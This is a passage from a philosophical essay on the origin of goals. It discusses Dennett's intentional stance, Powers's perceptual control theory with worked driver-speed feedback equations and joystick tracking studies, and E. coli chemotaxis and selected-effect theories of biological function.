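Another system's goals can matter in two ways, though. Bennett discusses a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a drinks machine that accepts US quarters and a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa. In the United States, the machine makes an error when it accepts a quarter-balboa. After its owners move it to Panama, accepting a quarter is the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett concludes that the owners' wishes determine what counts as an error. Bennett points out that these wishes are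 about how the machine should work now, so they are not facts about where it came from.

The thermostat shows the same difference. Whether a cold room counts as a failure depends on what the owner wants now, but the setting depends on whatever last turned the dial. If a book falls on the dial and turns it to 14°C, the thermostat will keep the room at 14°C, though nobody wants that. The owner's wish for 20°C also caused the earlier setting physically, by moving her hand. Like the infected ant's goal of climbing, the setting didn't have to come from another goal.

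The critic can reply that a falling book only changes the thermostat's setting, and that people with goals still had to build a device that could have a goal. That is true of thermostats, but no engineer built the owner's body, which also controls its temperature and must keep it between roughly 35 and 40°C. Breeders may have chosen sheepdogs for their love of herding, but nobody chose to make dogs get thirsty. If a creator did, as Hume supposed, we would have to ask where the creator's goals came from.

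Perhaps evolution gives organisms their goals, as an owner gives a thermostat its goal. Principia Cybernetica Web says that designers give artificial systems their primary goals, whereas natural selection has built the goal of survival into living things. Dennett goes further and treats animals' goals as derived from the "purposes" of Mother Nature, his name for natural selection. Bennett objects that people could tell from animals' behavior what they wanted for centuries before anyone thought of evolution.

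Bennett seems right that we can identify a dog's goal without knowing the dog's ancestry. Natural selection may still be how the dog came to have the goal, but then the word "derived" is misleading. Natural selection has no wishes to act on, as a thermostat's owner does, and Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, agrees that it has no foresight. So if it gives animals their goals, it doesn't do so by passing on a goal of its own.

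### What is good for the system

Bedau thinks instead that the marble has no goal because its settling at the bottom does nobody any good. The conditions he rejects all concern how a system moves and what causes it to move.

To test this, Bedau imagines a creature that stays upright by keeping a marble-like object at the bottom of a bowl-like one in its organ of balance. He also imagines people who put a marble in a bowl on a table to see how steady the table is. The marble obeys the same laws as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a system with goals. Bedau argues that the larger system's complexity doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system with many planets and moons is also complex, and putting a marble and bowl in one wouldn't give them a goal.

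On Bedau's account, something is good for a thing only if it promotes or is part of that thing's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would disappear without it. This would explain why organisms, unlike thermostats, don't need an owner who benefits from what they do. A woodpecker that hunts for grubs benefits itself.

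The falling book is a problem for this view. A thermostat that keeps an empty house at 14°C by accident may benefit nobody. Bedau allows that a goal-directed system need not do any good, as long as a suitable person believed or intended that it would, but nobody intended 14°C. The thermostat still counteracts every draught, and we still need to know that it is set to 14°C to predict when the boiler will come on. Bedau could say that its goal is still 20°C and that it is malfunctioning, but he would then be describing what the owner wanted rather than what the thermostat does.

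The organ of balance shows only that a marble can become useful by serving a creature that already has goals, not that the creature has those goals because they are good for it. Benefit also can't explain why the Sun has no goal, since the Sun's steady heat benefits nearly everything on Earth. Bedau offers benefit only as a necessary condition, so the Sun doesn't refute him, but some further condition must exclude it.

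Bedau's account may also be circular. If a plant's interests are simply its goals, he has explained goals by goals. He answers that there are other theories of value, and that even if "goal" and "good" can be defined only in terms of each other, the definitions can still be informative. He may well be right, but saying that a plant has interests doesn't help much to explain why it has goals and a whirlpool doesn't, unless someone also explains why the whirlpool has no interests.

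### Dennett's reply

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) proposes studying systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. His *True Believers* (1981) argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

He compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, although they would need the physical stance if someone filled it with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs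 to get what it wants. We would predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

This need not mean that everything has goals. A lectern behaves as it would if it wanted to stay where it is, but we already knew that it wouldn't move, so attributing this desire to it tells us nothing new. Attributing a goal to a dog is informative because it lets us predict things that we could hardly work out from the dog's nerves and muscles.

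Dennett insists that these predictions rest on objective patterns. Suppose Martians could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including every vibration of a stockbroker's voice as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with much the same effect on the market. So the existence of goals doesn't depend on an observer's ignorance of the physics, though someone has to adopt the intentional stance to notice them.

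Bennett thinks Dennett is too ready to attribute wants and thoughts to thermostats. In his view, we should attribute them only if they unify behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal always waves its tentacles towards its mouth when it detects a certain chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour well enough. But if another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills to get food, in response to different sights and smells, only the food connects these episodes. A thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of response, so it fails this test. Dennett replies that the differences are only of degree. No system responds perfectly to its reasons, and what one theorist sees as a single goal may be another's shorthand for a list of simple reactions.

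Dennett thinks that if we can reliably predict what a dog will do by assuming it wants water, we can stop asking whether it really does. Like Hume, he also holds that questions of purpose usually end at a basic desire, such as comfort or survival.

If we can predict the thermostat by treating it as aiming at 20°C, we still need to explain how it came to have that aim. A falling book could have changed its setting so that we would predict it as aiming at 14°C instead. Dennett himself asks why the intentional stance works. He answers that engineers designed the thermostat that way and that evolution designed people that way. He adds that these answers are true but uninformative until we also know how the machinery works.

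Dennett's reply postpones the question of where goals come from, but also makes it easier to answer. If having a goal means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, we only have to find what causes that pattern.

We may even need to know something about these causes before we can trust our predictions. Bennett imagines an animal that has got food by running, swimming and climbing, and that must now dig for it. Its past successes could have come from unrelated reactions that all happened to bring it food. Leaving special creation aside, he thinks we can justifiably expect it to dig only if its ancestors passed on a whole set of mechanisms because those mechanisms got them food, or if the animal has learned for itself that digging works.

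## A driver holding a speed, and goals set by higher goals

A driver who keeps her car at 100 km/h on a motorway works rather like a thermostat. She compares the speedometer with the speed she wants and presses or releases the accelerator until they match. Cruise control does this automatically at a speed she sets with a button, but nobody can set the speed she wants that way. Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, points out that she can ignore a speed limit sign, and may even speed up to annoy a passenger who asks her to slow down. So whatever sets the speed she wants must be inside her.

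William Powers, a physicist and engineer, thought that another feedback loop sets the goal. He began to develop his perceptual control theory in the 1950s, and Powers (1973) summed it up by saying that behaviour is the process by which organisms control what they sense. In his theory, people and animals contain many layers of feedback loops, and the loops in each layer supply the goals of the loops below.

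### One loop in numbers

Let r be the speed the driver wants, which is her reference signal, and p the speed she perceives. Her output, o, is how hard she presses the accelerator, measured as the speed this would give the car on a flat road without wind. The disturbance, d, is how much a hill or the wind would change the speed if she kept her foot still. So

p = o + d

She presses harder the further her speed falls below the one she wants. If the gain, G, is the strength of this response, then

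o = G(r − p)

Substituting for o gives p = G(r − p) + d. Collecting the terms in p gives (1 + G)p = Gr + d, and therefore

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose she wants to drive at 100 km/h and her gain is 50. On a flat road, d is 0 and her speed settles at 5000/51, or about 98.0 km/h. She comes to a hill that would slow the car by 20 km/h if she did nothing, so d is −20. Her speed settles at 4980/51, or about 97.6 km/h. Her output rises from 98.0 to 117.6, which cancels nearly all of the hill's effect. She doesn't need to notice the hill, and she would make the same correction for a headwind or a heavy trailer that slowed the car as much.

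Her speed stays slightly below 100 because, in this model, an error of zero would mean no pressure on the accelerator. A higher gain narrows the gap, and with a gain of 500 her speed on the flat would be 99.8 km/h. But people take time to react, and someone who responds strongly to out-of-date information will overcorrect, like the machine that swung more and more widely as it followed a light.

The driver's output changes with every hill, but the speed she perceives hardly changes. If we know what speed she wants, we can predict how long her journey will take, but not how much fuel she will use. Cziko describes a computer task with the same pattern. A participant used a handle to keep a cursor on a target while the computer disturbed the cursor's position. In one run of about 30 seconds, the handle's movements almost exactly mirrored the disturbance, which the participant couldn't see (a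 correlation of −0.996), but had little relation to the cursor's movements, which he could see (0.179).

Powers tested what people's goals are by seeing which disturbances they resist. If Mr Smith is walking down the street for exercise, he will probably refuse a lift. If he wants a newspaper and hears that the shop has sold out, he will probably turn towards the nearest vending machine. Warming a thermostat with a lamp tests in the same way whether it controls the room's temperature or its sensor's. The method can be hard to apply to people. In a game that Powers devised, one player thinks of a pattern for four coins, such as any three in a straight line, and corrects the other player's moves whenever they break it. The other player can watch every correction and still struggle to guess the pattern.

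### Loops that set the goals of other loops

Suppose that at five o'clock the driver is 100 km from a town and wants to get there at six. She needs to average 100 km/h, but gets stuck in a queue and covers only 45 km in the first half hour. If she drives the remaining 55 km at 100 km/h, she will arrive at 6:03.

According to Powers's theory, a second loop compares the arrival time the driver expects with the one she wants. Its output goes to the speed loop as a reference signal, not to her muscles, and raises the speed she wants to 110 km/h. With a gain of 50, the speed loop would settle at only 107.8 km/h, so she would still be slightly late. The arrival loop can correct this by raising the reference signal to 112.2 km/h, which gives an actual speed of 110 km/h.

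A third loop sets the arrival time. The driver wants to hear her daughter play in a concert, and has allowed a few minutes to find a seat. If the school phones at 5:30 to say the concert will start ten minutes late, she can arrive at 6:10. The speed she wants then falls to about 83 km/h, although nothing about the car or the road has changed.

This gives the word "supergoal" a mechanical meaning. One goal is the supergoal of another if the output of its loop is the other loop's reference signal. The loop above explains why the driver wants to go at 110 km/h, and the loops below, which move her foot, explain how she does it. Whether punctuality is the supergoal of her speed therefore depends on how her nervous system works, not on how we choose to describe her.

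It can be hard to establish that a higher loop has set a reference signal. Cziko gives fever as an example. A person with a rising fever shivers and fetches blankets even though she is already warmer than usual, because the temperature her body maintains has gone up. Cziko admits that it isn't completely clear how this happens. The fever shows that the reference signal has changed, but not that a higher loop changed it. A reference signal can also change without a higher loop, as when a book falls on a thermostat's dial.

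Cziko also describes a simple demonstration of two layers. A person holds her arm straight out, having been told to drop it to her side as soon as someone pushes down on her hand. When the push comes, she briefly pushes back, although her hand is being moved the way she intends to move it. Powers's theory predicts this, because the loop that holds up her arm reacts before the higher loop has changed the lower loop's reference signal. But a fast reflex followed by a slower decision would also produce a moment of resistance, even if the decision didn't work by resetting the reflex.

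### Testing the theory with a joystick

Most of the quantitative evidence for the theory comes from tracking tasks. In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) asked 20 adults to use a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved unpredictably up and down a screen. Each participant did three blocks of 15 one-minute runs, the first two on the same day and the third at least a week later.

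The researchers fitted a single feedback loop to each person's first block. It had four adjustable numbers: the reference signal (the distance the person tries to keep between cursor and target), the delay before the person responds, the gain, and a damping constant that makes the output fade. At each time step, the model adds an amount proportional to the error to its output and subtracts a fraction of its current output. If the error stays constant, the output settles at a fixed multiple of the error, as it does in the driver's equation.

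The researchers then used each person's model to predict where she would move the cursor in later runs with new target movements. The average prediction error was 2.05% of the target's range in the second block and 1.82% a week later. Although the fitted numbers differed between people and stayed fairly stable for each person, models fitted to other participants did almost as well, with errors of 2.11% and 1.91%.

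These errors are small, but the task made small errors likely. Parker and colleagues had set each participant's difficulty so that the cursor stayed within 3% of the target, on average, in practice runs. A trivial model that always put the cursor on the target would therefore probably have been wrong by about 3% or less. The feedback model did better, but not by a huge margin. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020), a review of tracking studies, recommends that researchers compare the theory's models with others.

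A more serious criticism is that people sometimes respond too quickly for simple feedback to explain. A person needs at least about 100 milliseconds to see an error and start correcting it by hand. Parker, Weightman and colleagues analysed the tracking of 28 people in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (2020). When the target moved irregularly, the cursor lagged 221 milliseconds behind it on average. When the target moved up and down in a regular wave, the lag was only 54 milliseconds. So people must somehow anticipate a regular target, and many researchers conclude that the brain builds a model of the world and uses it to predict what will happen.

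The researchers, who work with Powers's theory, tried a smaller change. They let the model combine the target's position with its velocity, so the loop kept the cursor close to where the target was about to be. This version fitted people's movements better than the original for regular targets once the assumed delay was longer than 170 milliseconds, but it had no advantage for irregular targets at realistic delays. The result shows that feedback can cope with delays if a person perceives where things are heading, but this explanation accepts that people predict. A full account would have to explain why they predict with regular targets and not with irregular ones. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, a review of engineers' models, likewise notes that people who can see the target and the cursor separately can use a huge variety of strategies.

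The criticism is about how people reach a goal, so one goal might still set another even if the criticism is correct. The tracking experiments provide little evidence about whether goals set other goals, because the experimenter told the participants what to aim for. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* mentions models of people catching fly balls and choosing nurses' work schedules, but says that researchers have reliably distinguished individuals only in simple motor control. The claim that a mother's wish to hear her daughter's concert is also a reference signal extends the theory far beyond the joystick experiments.

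### Conflicts and shared subgoals

Even if people's goals do set one another, they may not form a neat hierarchy. Suppose the driver has a passenger who feels sick above 90 km/h. She wants to drive at 110 to arrive on time, and at 90 to look after him. If two separate loops act on the car's speed, each with a gain of 50, then on a flat road

p = (50 × 110 + 50 × 90) / (1 + 50 + 50) ≈ 99.0

She arrives late and the passenger still feels sick. The punctuality loop's output is about +550 and the comfort loop's is about −450. No car could respond to outputs this large, but they show the effect of the conflict. She is pressing hard on the accelerator and the brake at the same time, and nearly all of her effort cancels out.

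A higher loop could end the conflict by choosing a single speed, but only if such a loop exists. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, reviews psychological research on human goals as a guide to building artificial agents. He thinks people have a few independent goals at the top, and cites a classification with five groups: morality and spirituality, personal growth, avoiding harm, relationships, and competence. A person's desire to explore can conflict with her desire for safety, and there may be no higher goal that both serve.

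According to Muraven, people still manage to act by selecting one goal and suppressing the others. Their choice depends partly on how much they value each outcome and how likely they think they are to achieve it, but habit and reminders also matter. An author may stop writing when her phone chimes, even if writing matters more to her than the message. The chime explains why she switched goals, but she didn't switch to serve a higher one.

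A subgoal can also serve several supergoals. Students may study in a group both to learn and to see their friends, though Muraven notes that they may learn less than they would alone. The driver may also stop at a café both because she is hungry and because her passenger needs air. This is compatible with Powers's theory if several higher loops can contribute to the same reference signal. "Why did she stop?" then has two correct answers, and her goals form a network rather than a tree in which each goal has only one supergoal.

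Such a network still has a top and a bottom, as long as no goal sets its own reference signal through other goals. Kate the surgeon may be an exception, since Schmidtz thinks she lives for her work and family and that they also help keep her alive. A network without such circles can have several top goals, and the regress objection applies to each.

### What sets the highest reference signal

Cziko supposes that Mr Smith wants the newspaper to check share prices, perhaps so that he can retire comfortably. Like Hume's man, Mr Smith will eventually run out of reasons. Powers proposed eleven levels of loops for humans, so in his theory the chain must end with at least one reference signal that no higher loop sets.

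His answer relies on variables that the body must keep within limits to stay alive, such as the amount of glucose in the blood. Powers called these intrinsic variables, and thought that people and animals inherit reference levels for them. When an intrinsic variable stays too far from its level, the loops that control behaviour start to change at random, a process he called reorganisation. If a change brings the variable back, reorganisation stops and the new arrangement stays. In *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, Powers (2009) gives the example of an animal that can't find enough food. Its ways of looking for food keep changing until one works or the animal starves.

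Reorganisation therefore differs from learning by reward. Theories of reinforcement say that a good result makes an animal repeat what it did, whereas in Powers's theory a bad result makes it change what it does and a good result leaves things as they are.

*Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, a later chapter of Cziko's book, applies the idea to a teenager who learned to drive in summer and now drives on snow for the first time. He takes a corner at his usual 15 miles per hour and skids. He doesn't know what speed would be safe, so he has to try several. He may also learn to notice ice, and to brake and steer more gently. He keeps the changes that serve a higher goal, getting round the corner safely.

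Random changes may take too long to find a solution. Powers admitted that for about twenty years he and his colleagues assumed that reorganisation would work before the animal died. In 1980 he found a better method in a book about how the bacterium *E. coli* swims. Suppose the strengths of the young driver's steering and braking both drift slowly. While his errors shrink, both strengths keep drifting at the same rates, but when his errors grow, each strength starts to drift at a new, randomly chosen rate. In one model with two variables, this method was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random from one arrangement to another, and the advantage grew with the number of variables.

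Powers then tested the method on a simulated arm with 14 joint angles and a loop for each. At first every loop affected every joint, so the loops interfered with one another. Reorganisation adjusted all 196 connections until most of the unwanted ones had disappeared and each loop could control its own joint. The simulation shows that random changes can remove conflicts without a plan. But Powers had decided in advance which angle each loop would control, so the arm acquired better ways of reaching its existing goals without acquiring new ones.

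He could only suggest that new goals might arise when the highest existing loops can no longer cope and spare nerve cells form another layer above them. Muraven, in *Creating Complex Goals*, gives a more detailed account of how this could happen in a child. A baby wants to be close to its caregiver and also wants to explore, but can't do both. Eventually it finds that a smile from across the room is nearly as good as being held, and starts to look for smiles. Later it may want praise, good marks and the approval of society. Muraven illustrates this account rather than testing it, but it reverses the usual picture of a hierarchy, because the most general goals form after the simple ones they seem to explain.

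This would also be a better explanation than blood glucose for the driver's wish to hear the concert. Powers's theory requires some inherited reference level behind the wish, and it is hard to see which bodily variable a school concert could regulate. An inherited need for closeness to other people is more plausible. However, if theorists can add an inherited need whenever they can't otherwise explain a goal, the theory will fit any behaviour. Powers saw a similar danger in reorganisation, saying there was a strong temptation to use it as a general explanation for every difficulty.

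### Whether reorganisation has a goal of its own

Reorganisation looks goal-directed because it can reduce an error in many different ways and starts again if the error returns. In a 2013 email, Powers wondered whether it might be the work of "a separate system that has the goal of reducing error signals", whatever those signals were about. Muraven's account similarly requires the child to have a tendency to reduce conflict between its goals. Both may therefore seem to explain goals by introducing another goal.

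But this goal is not a supergoal of the others in Powers's sense. Reorganisation changes how the driver's loops work and connect, and then stops, without sending them a reference signal. The driver isn't going to the concert to reduce her error signals, just as Kate doesn't operate on people to settle on a career.

A general tendency to reduce errors also can't explain why a driver has one goal rather than another. An error is a gap between what she perceives and what she wants, and she can close it by changing either one. If she is always late, she could leave earlier or stop caring about punctuality. People do sometimes give up goals in this way, but a hungry animal that stopped wanting food would die. If reorganisation is to keep animals alive, there must be some reference levels it can't change.

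Those levels are inherited, and Cziko traces them to natural selection. Robins stay away from hawks and close to earthworms because earlier robins that behaved otherwise left few descendants. Natural selection has no reference level, but in reorganisation a reference level determines which random changes survive, so Cziko describes reorganisation as a purposeful kind of evolution.

Computer models of evolution can make this hard to see. Powers complained that programmers got such models to work by letting simulated organisms survive if they had merely moved closer to a solution, which meant the programmer had supplied a goal and measured the distance to it. He also objected that a real organism either reproduces or doesn't. But its chances of reproducing can vary. A robin that is slightly better at finding worms is slightly more likely to raise chicks, without anyone having to measure how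 close it is to a perfect robin.

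## A bacterium, and goals produced by natural selection

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose swimming inspired Powers's method of random change, has no brain or nerves. Yet if sugar dissolves nearby, the bacterium usually ends up where there is more sugar. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis, and they know in detail how *E. coli* does it.

### How the bacterium climbs towards sugar

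Each cell has six to eight flagella, which are stiff filaments that turn like corkscrews. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles in place, then sets off in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about one second on average and covers about 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. In a thin liquid, the new direction differs from the old one by 68° on average. Even without tumbling, the cell couldn't hold a straight course for long, because the random motion of the surrounding water can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds.

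*Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium compares concentrations at different times. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* and *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describe the chemistry.

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar, bind to receptors in the cell's membrane.
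2. The receptors change shape, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA's job is to start a reaction that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. With CheA less active, less CheY carries phosphate.
4. CheY that carries phosphate drifts to the flagella's motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. With less of it about, the cell runs for longer before it tumbles.
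5. Meanwhile, one enzyme adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. This gradually cancels the effect of the attractant on CheA. Because it takes time, the number of tags reflects the concentration a few seconds ago.

The tags are the cell's memory. Some models of the chemistry contain as many as 158 differential equations, but *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* notes that one or two can often describe the part that controls swimming. In a very simple version, c is the concentration now, m is the concentration stored in the memory, and λ is the number of tumbles per second:

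dm/dt = (c − m) / τ

λ = λ₀ − k(c − m)

Here τ is roughly how long the memory m takes to catch up with the concentration c, λ₀ is the cell's usual tumbling rate, and k is how strongly the cell responds. If the concentration stays the same, m catches up with c and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. If the concentration rises steadily at a rate g, m settles at gτ below c, so the tumbling rate falls to λ₀ − kgτ. If the concentration is falling, g is negative and the cell tumbles more often. These tumbling rates don't depend on the absolute concentration, and *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* reports that the real cell also responds only to differences.

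A small difference in the length of runs is enough to move a cell up the gradient. Suppose for simplicity that the cell can swim only straight up or straight down the gradient, at 35 micrometres per second, and that its runs last 1.2 seconds going up and 0.9 seconds going down. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.3 seconds and leaves the cell 10.5 micrometres further up. At that rate it climbs a millimetre in a little under four minutes, even though every tumble points it in a random direction.

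No part of this mechanism needs to represent reaching the sugar. The receptors register the present concentration and the tags record a recent one. The tags arguably represent that past concentration, but nothing represents a concentration that the cell is trying to reach. The cell therefore has no counterpart to the thermostat's 20°C. The nearest thing is its usual tumbling rate, but a cell surrounded by sugar tumbles at the same rate as a cell in plain water.

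The behaviour is still plastic and persistent, since the cell can climb from any starting point and resumes climbing if a current carries it back down. So the cell has a goal in the broad sense. This is awkward for Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed processes might all depend on an inner state that represents the endpoint. He accepts that if these processes share no such mechanism, they may not form a natural kind, a group that belongs together in nature rather than only in people's minds.

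### What the climbing is for

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that we explain a thing teleologically when we say that it exists because of something it does. Dresow and Love, in *Teleonomy* (2023), give the scheme as "some X exists because it does Z". In biology the X and the Z belong to different generations, so the effect does not cause its own cause, even though the scheme sounds that way. Today's bacteria have a chemical memory because similar memories helped earlier bacteria find food. Dresow and Love point out that such an explanation is at once causal, historical and teleological.

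Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into a theory of biological functions. On their view, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait in the organism's ancestors. Swimming also stirs the water, but this isn't its function because it didn't help the ancestors leave descendants. The theory also explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. If a mutation stops a cell from adding tags to its receptors, the cell's memory no longer works, but the receptors are still there because they helped its ancestors find food.

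Natural selection seems to have shaped chemotaxis for finding food. In the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*, all 34 substances known to activate eight well-studied receptors can feed the cell. Another receptor also responds to substances that the cell can't use. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* compares how tightly this receptor binds 15 similar compounds. The only one the bacterium can grow on fills half the receptors at a concentration of about 7 micromolar, while the others need 63 micromolar on average.

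The history can start without anyone wanting anything. Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that makes its runs slightly longer when sugar is increasing. The cell finds a little more food, so its line grows by 1% more per generation than the others. Ignoring chance, its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, or roughly two months if the cells divide once an hour. Chance would wipe out most such mutants early on, but in a large population the mutation can happen again.

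This process has no goals, yet it explains where the bacterium's goal came from. An accidental mutation brought the cells more food, which led to more descendants. In Hale's terms, the explanation is non-transmissive because it doesn't require the ancestors or natural selection to have had a goal that they passed on. It also explains why the cells move towards sugar rather than away from it, since cells that moved away would have left fewer descendants. The process requires cells that already survive and reproduce, so it can't explain how the first of them arose.

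The bacterium can't replace the goal it inherits. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) counts the levels at which a system controls itself. A system has one level if information inside it helps determine what it does next, and a second if it also produced that information, for example by learning a new setting. Farnsworth gives *E. coli* one level because it inherits its control loop from its parent and can't rewrite it.

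### A word for purpose without foresight

Before Wright's analysis, many biologists worried that talk of purpose would commit them to believing that future events cause present ones, or that mysterious vital forces exist. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling goal-directed systems "teleonomic", from the Greek for "end" and "law", so that biologists could describe an animal's behaviour as directed to an end without implying that the end causes it.

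Mayr took up the word "teleonomic" in 1961 but applied it only to systems guided by a program. He called a bird's migration teleonomic but denied that evolution is, since no program guides evolution towards anything. Another of his examples was a bacterium moving towards oxygen. But a program doesn't have to encode the endpoint of that movement, because the bacterium's genes help to make receptors, enzymes and motors, none of which needs to contain a description of where the cell ends up. Nagel objected that a knee jerk is as programmed as anything else in the body but doesn't seem to be directed to a goal.

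Other biologists used the word even more broadly. George Williams used it for a field of study, and Jacques Monod used it for the "project" of every living thing, which he thought was to pass on what is characteristic of its species. Dresow and Love think the word lost its usefulness partly because its meaning had broadened, and partly because philosophers had meanwhile shown that explanations by natural selection are a respectable kind of teleology.

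Mayr insisted that when evolutionary biologists ask why a trait exists, they are asking how it came about, not what it is for. Dresow and Love reply that the history can answer both questions. An account of how the bacterium's memory evolved has to mention that it helped cells find food, which is also what the memory is for. The infected ant shows that history can't answer both questions for every behaviour.

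### Whether fitness is every organism's top goal

If finding food explains why the memory exists, and leaving descendants explains why finding food mattered, one might conclude that the bacterium climbs in order to leave descendants. Fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave, would then be the top goal, as evolutionary biologists often take it to be.

But an organism can pursue something other than what natural selection favoured. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler published experiments in which *E. coli* swam towards some chemicals that it couldn't digest and wasn't attracted to others that it could. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* adds that digestion seems to influence swimming in some bacteria, and perhaps in *E. coli* too. But in a dish with a useless attractant on one side and a food that doesn't attract the cell on the other, Adler's mechanism alone would take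 the cell towards the useless chemical, although its descendants would do better near the food.

Insects make similar mistakes. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions that some species that lay their eggs in water also lay them on panes of glass and the bonnets of cars. We could say that such an insect is seeking water and has mistaken the car for a pond, but then its goal is water, not descendants. If it were pursuing descendants, we would expect it to change its behaviour when its eggs dried up, as a driver presses the accelerator when a hill slows her down.

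The word "function" lets us say either that climbing is for reaching sugar or that it is for leaving descendants. Okasha considers a behaviour that has one effect, which causes another that increases fitness. The first effect must then increase fitness too, so which effect we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. But which of them the cell pursues depends on what its behaviour corrects for, and it corrects only for changes in the concentration of certain chemicals.

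Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest that the choice depends on the span of time we consider. They think it is as legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey as to say that its goal is to produce offspring, because these goals operate over very different timescales. This seems right as a warning against looking for a single goal for each animal. But a longer timescale doesn't by itself make the later outcome a supergoal. During a chase, the cheetah turns when the gazelle turns. To show that it also pursues offspring over the years, we would have to find that it adjusts its behaviour when it fails to have any. It would not be enough to find that cheetahs which hunt well have more cubs.

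Survival is no better a candidate for a universal top goal. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. DiFrisco and Gawne report that males kept away from females live longer. Natural selection favoured this behaviour, though it can look self-destructive, because males that behave this way leave more offspring.

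Natural selection doesn't always favour the organism's own fitness. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that stops males from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. The male ends up with far fewer working sperm, but they all carry the variant, so it spreads even though it lowers his fitness. Most of the fly's other traits help him to reproduce, but Okasha says a biologist who treats the fly as a single agent with a single goal will fail to understand this one.

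Okasha nevertheless defends treating fitness as if it were an organism's goal. Bodies have evolved many ways of suppressing such conflicts, so most of an organism's traits contribute to its fitness. Okasha calls this a unity of purpose. This unity is a fact about what the traits were selected for, and it doesn't show that the organism contains a goal of fitness from which its other goals get their status. As far as its behaviour shows, the bacterium's chain of purposes can end at getting more sugar, while the explanation of why it has that goal continues back through its ancestors.

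### A cell without ancestors

Explaining functions by history has the strange consequence that two physically identical cells can differ in whether their parts have functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning turning a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of himself. Suppose that lightning makes an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell instead. The copy has the same receptors, enzymes and motors, and it swims towards sugar just as well. But it has no ancestors, so its memory has no selected effect and, on Millikan and Neander's view, isn't for anything.

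Millikan accepted this consequence. She was offering a theory of what functions are in the actual world, where organisms have ancestors, not an analysis of what people would say about every imaginable case. Some other properties also depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one, but it is a forgery because of its different history.

This reply works better for functions than for goals. The copy's climbing is as plastic and persistent as any other cell's, and we would predict its movements in the same way, so it is hard to deny that it has the same goal in the broad sense. The copy is better described as having this goal by an extraordinary coincidence, just as a falling book can set a thermostat to 14°C. On this view, selected effects explain how real bacteria got their goals and what their behaviour is for, but they don't define what it is to have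 a goal. If the copy divides and the descendants that climb better leave more offspring, their memory will acquire a selected effect too.

### From a population to a single cell

Another objection is that natural selection explains facts about populations, but we wanted to know why this cell is swimming towards this sugar. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared selection to a school that admits children to a classroom only if they read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why any particular child does. Similarly, selection may explain why nearly all *E. coli* cells have a memory, but this cell has one because its parent did.

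The objection is right about the single act. The cell is still running because little of its CheY carries phosphate, and this explanation doesn't need to mention the cell's ancestors. The history of selection explains why cells with this mechanism exist.

Neander argued that selection does more than a school's admission test, because it affects which new traits are likely to arise. Suppose that a memory needs two parts, and that one cell in a population of a billion has the first. A mutation adds the second about once in ten million divisions. If the first part stays rare, probably no cell will have both for a very long time. If the first part is useful by itself and spreads to the whole population, about a hundred cells will acquire the second in the next generation. So any cell that has a working memory today may have it partly because selection made the earlier parts common. Mutation must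 still produce each new part, but answering the regress objection requires only a cause of the goal that isn't another goal, and a mutation is such a cause.

### What happens when biologists move things around

If natural selection produces goals, we still need to know which of its products can have them, since genes, cells, organs and whole animals all have an evolutionary history. Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to pick out the candidates. They ask whether a thing could keep itself going and reproduce for some time if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. If it could do so only after someone fitted it back into a particular position, it is probably part of something that has goals rather than a thing with goals of its own.

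| What we move | What would happen | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
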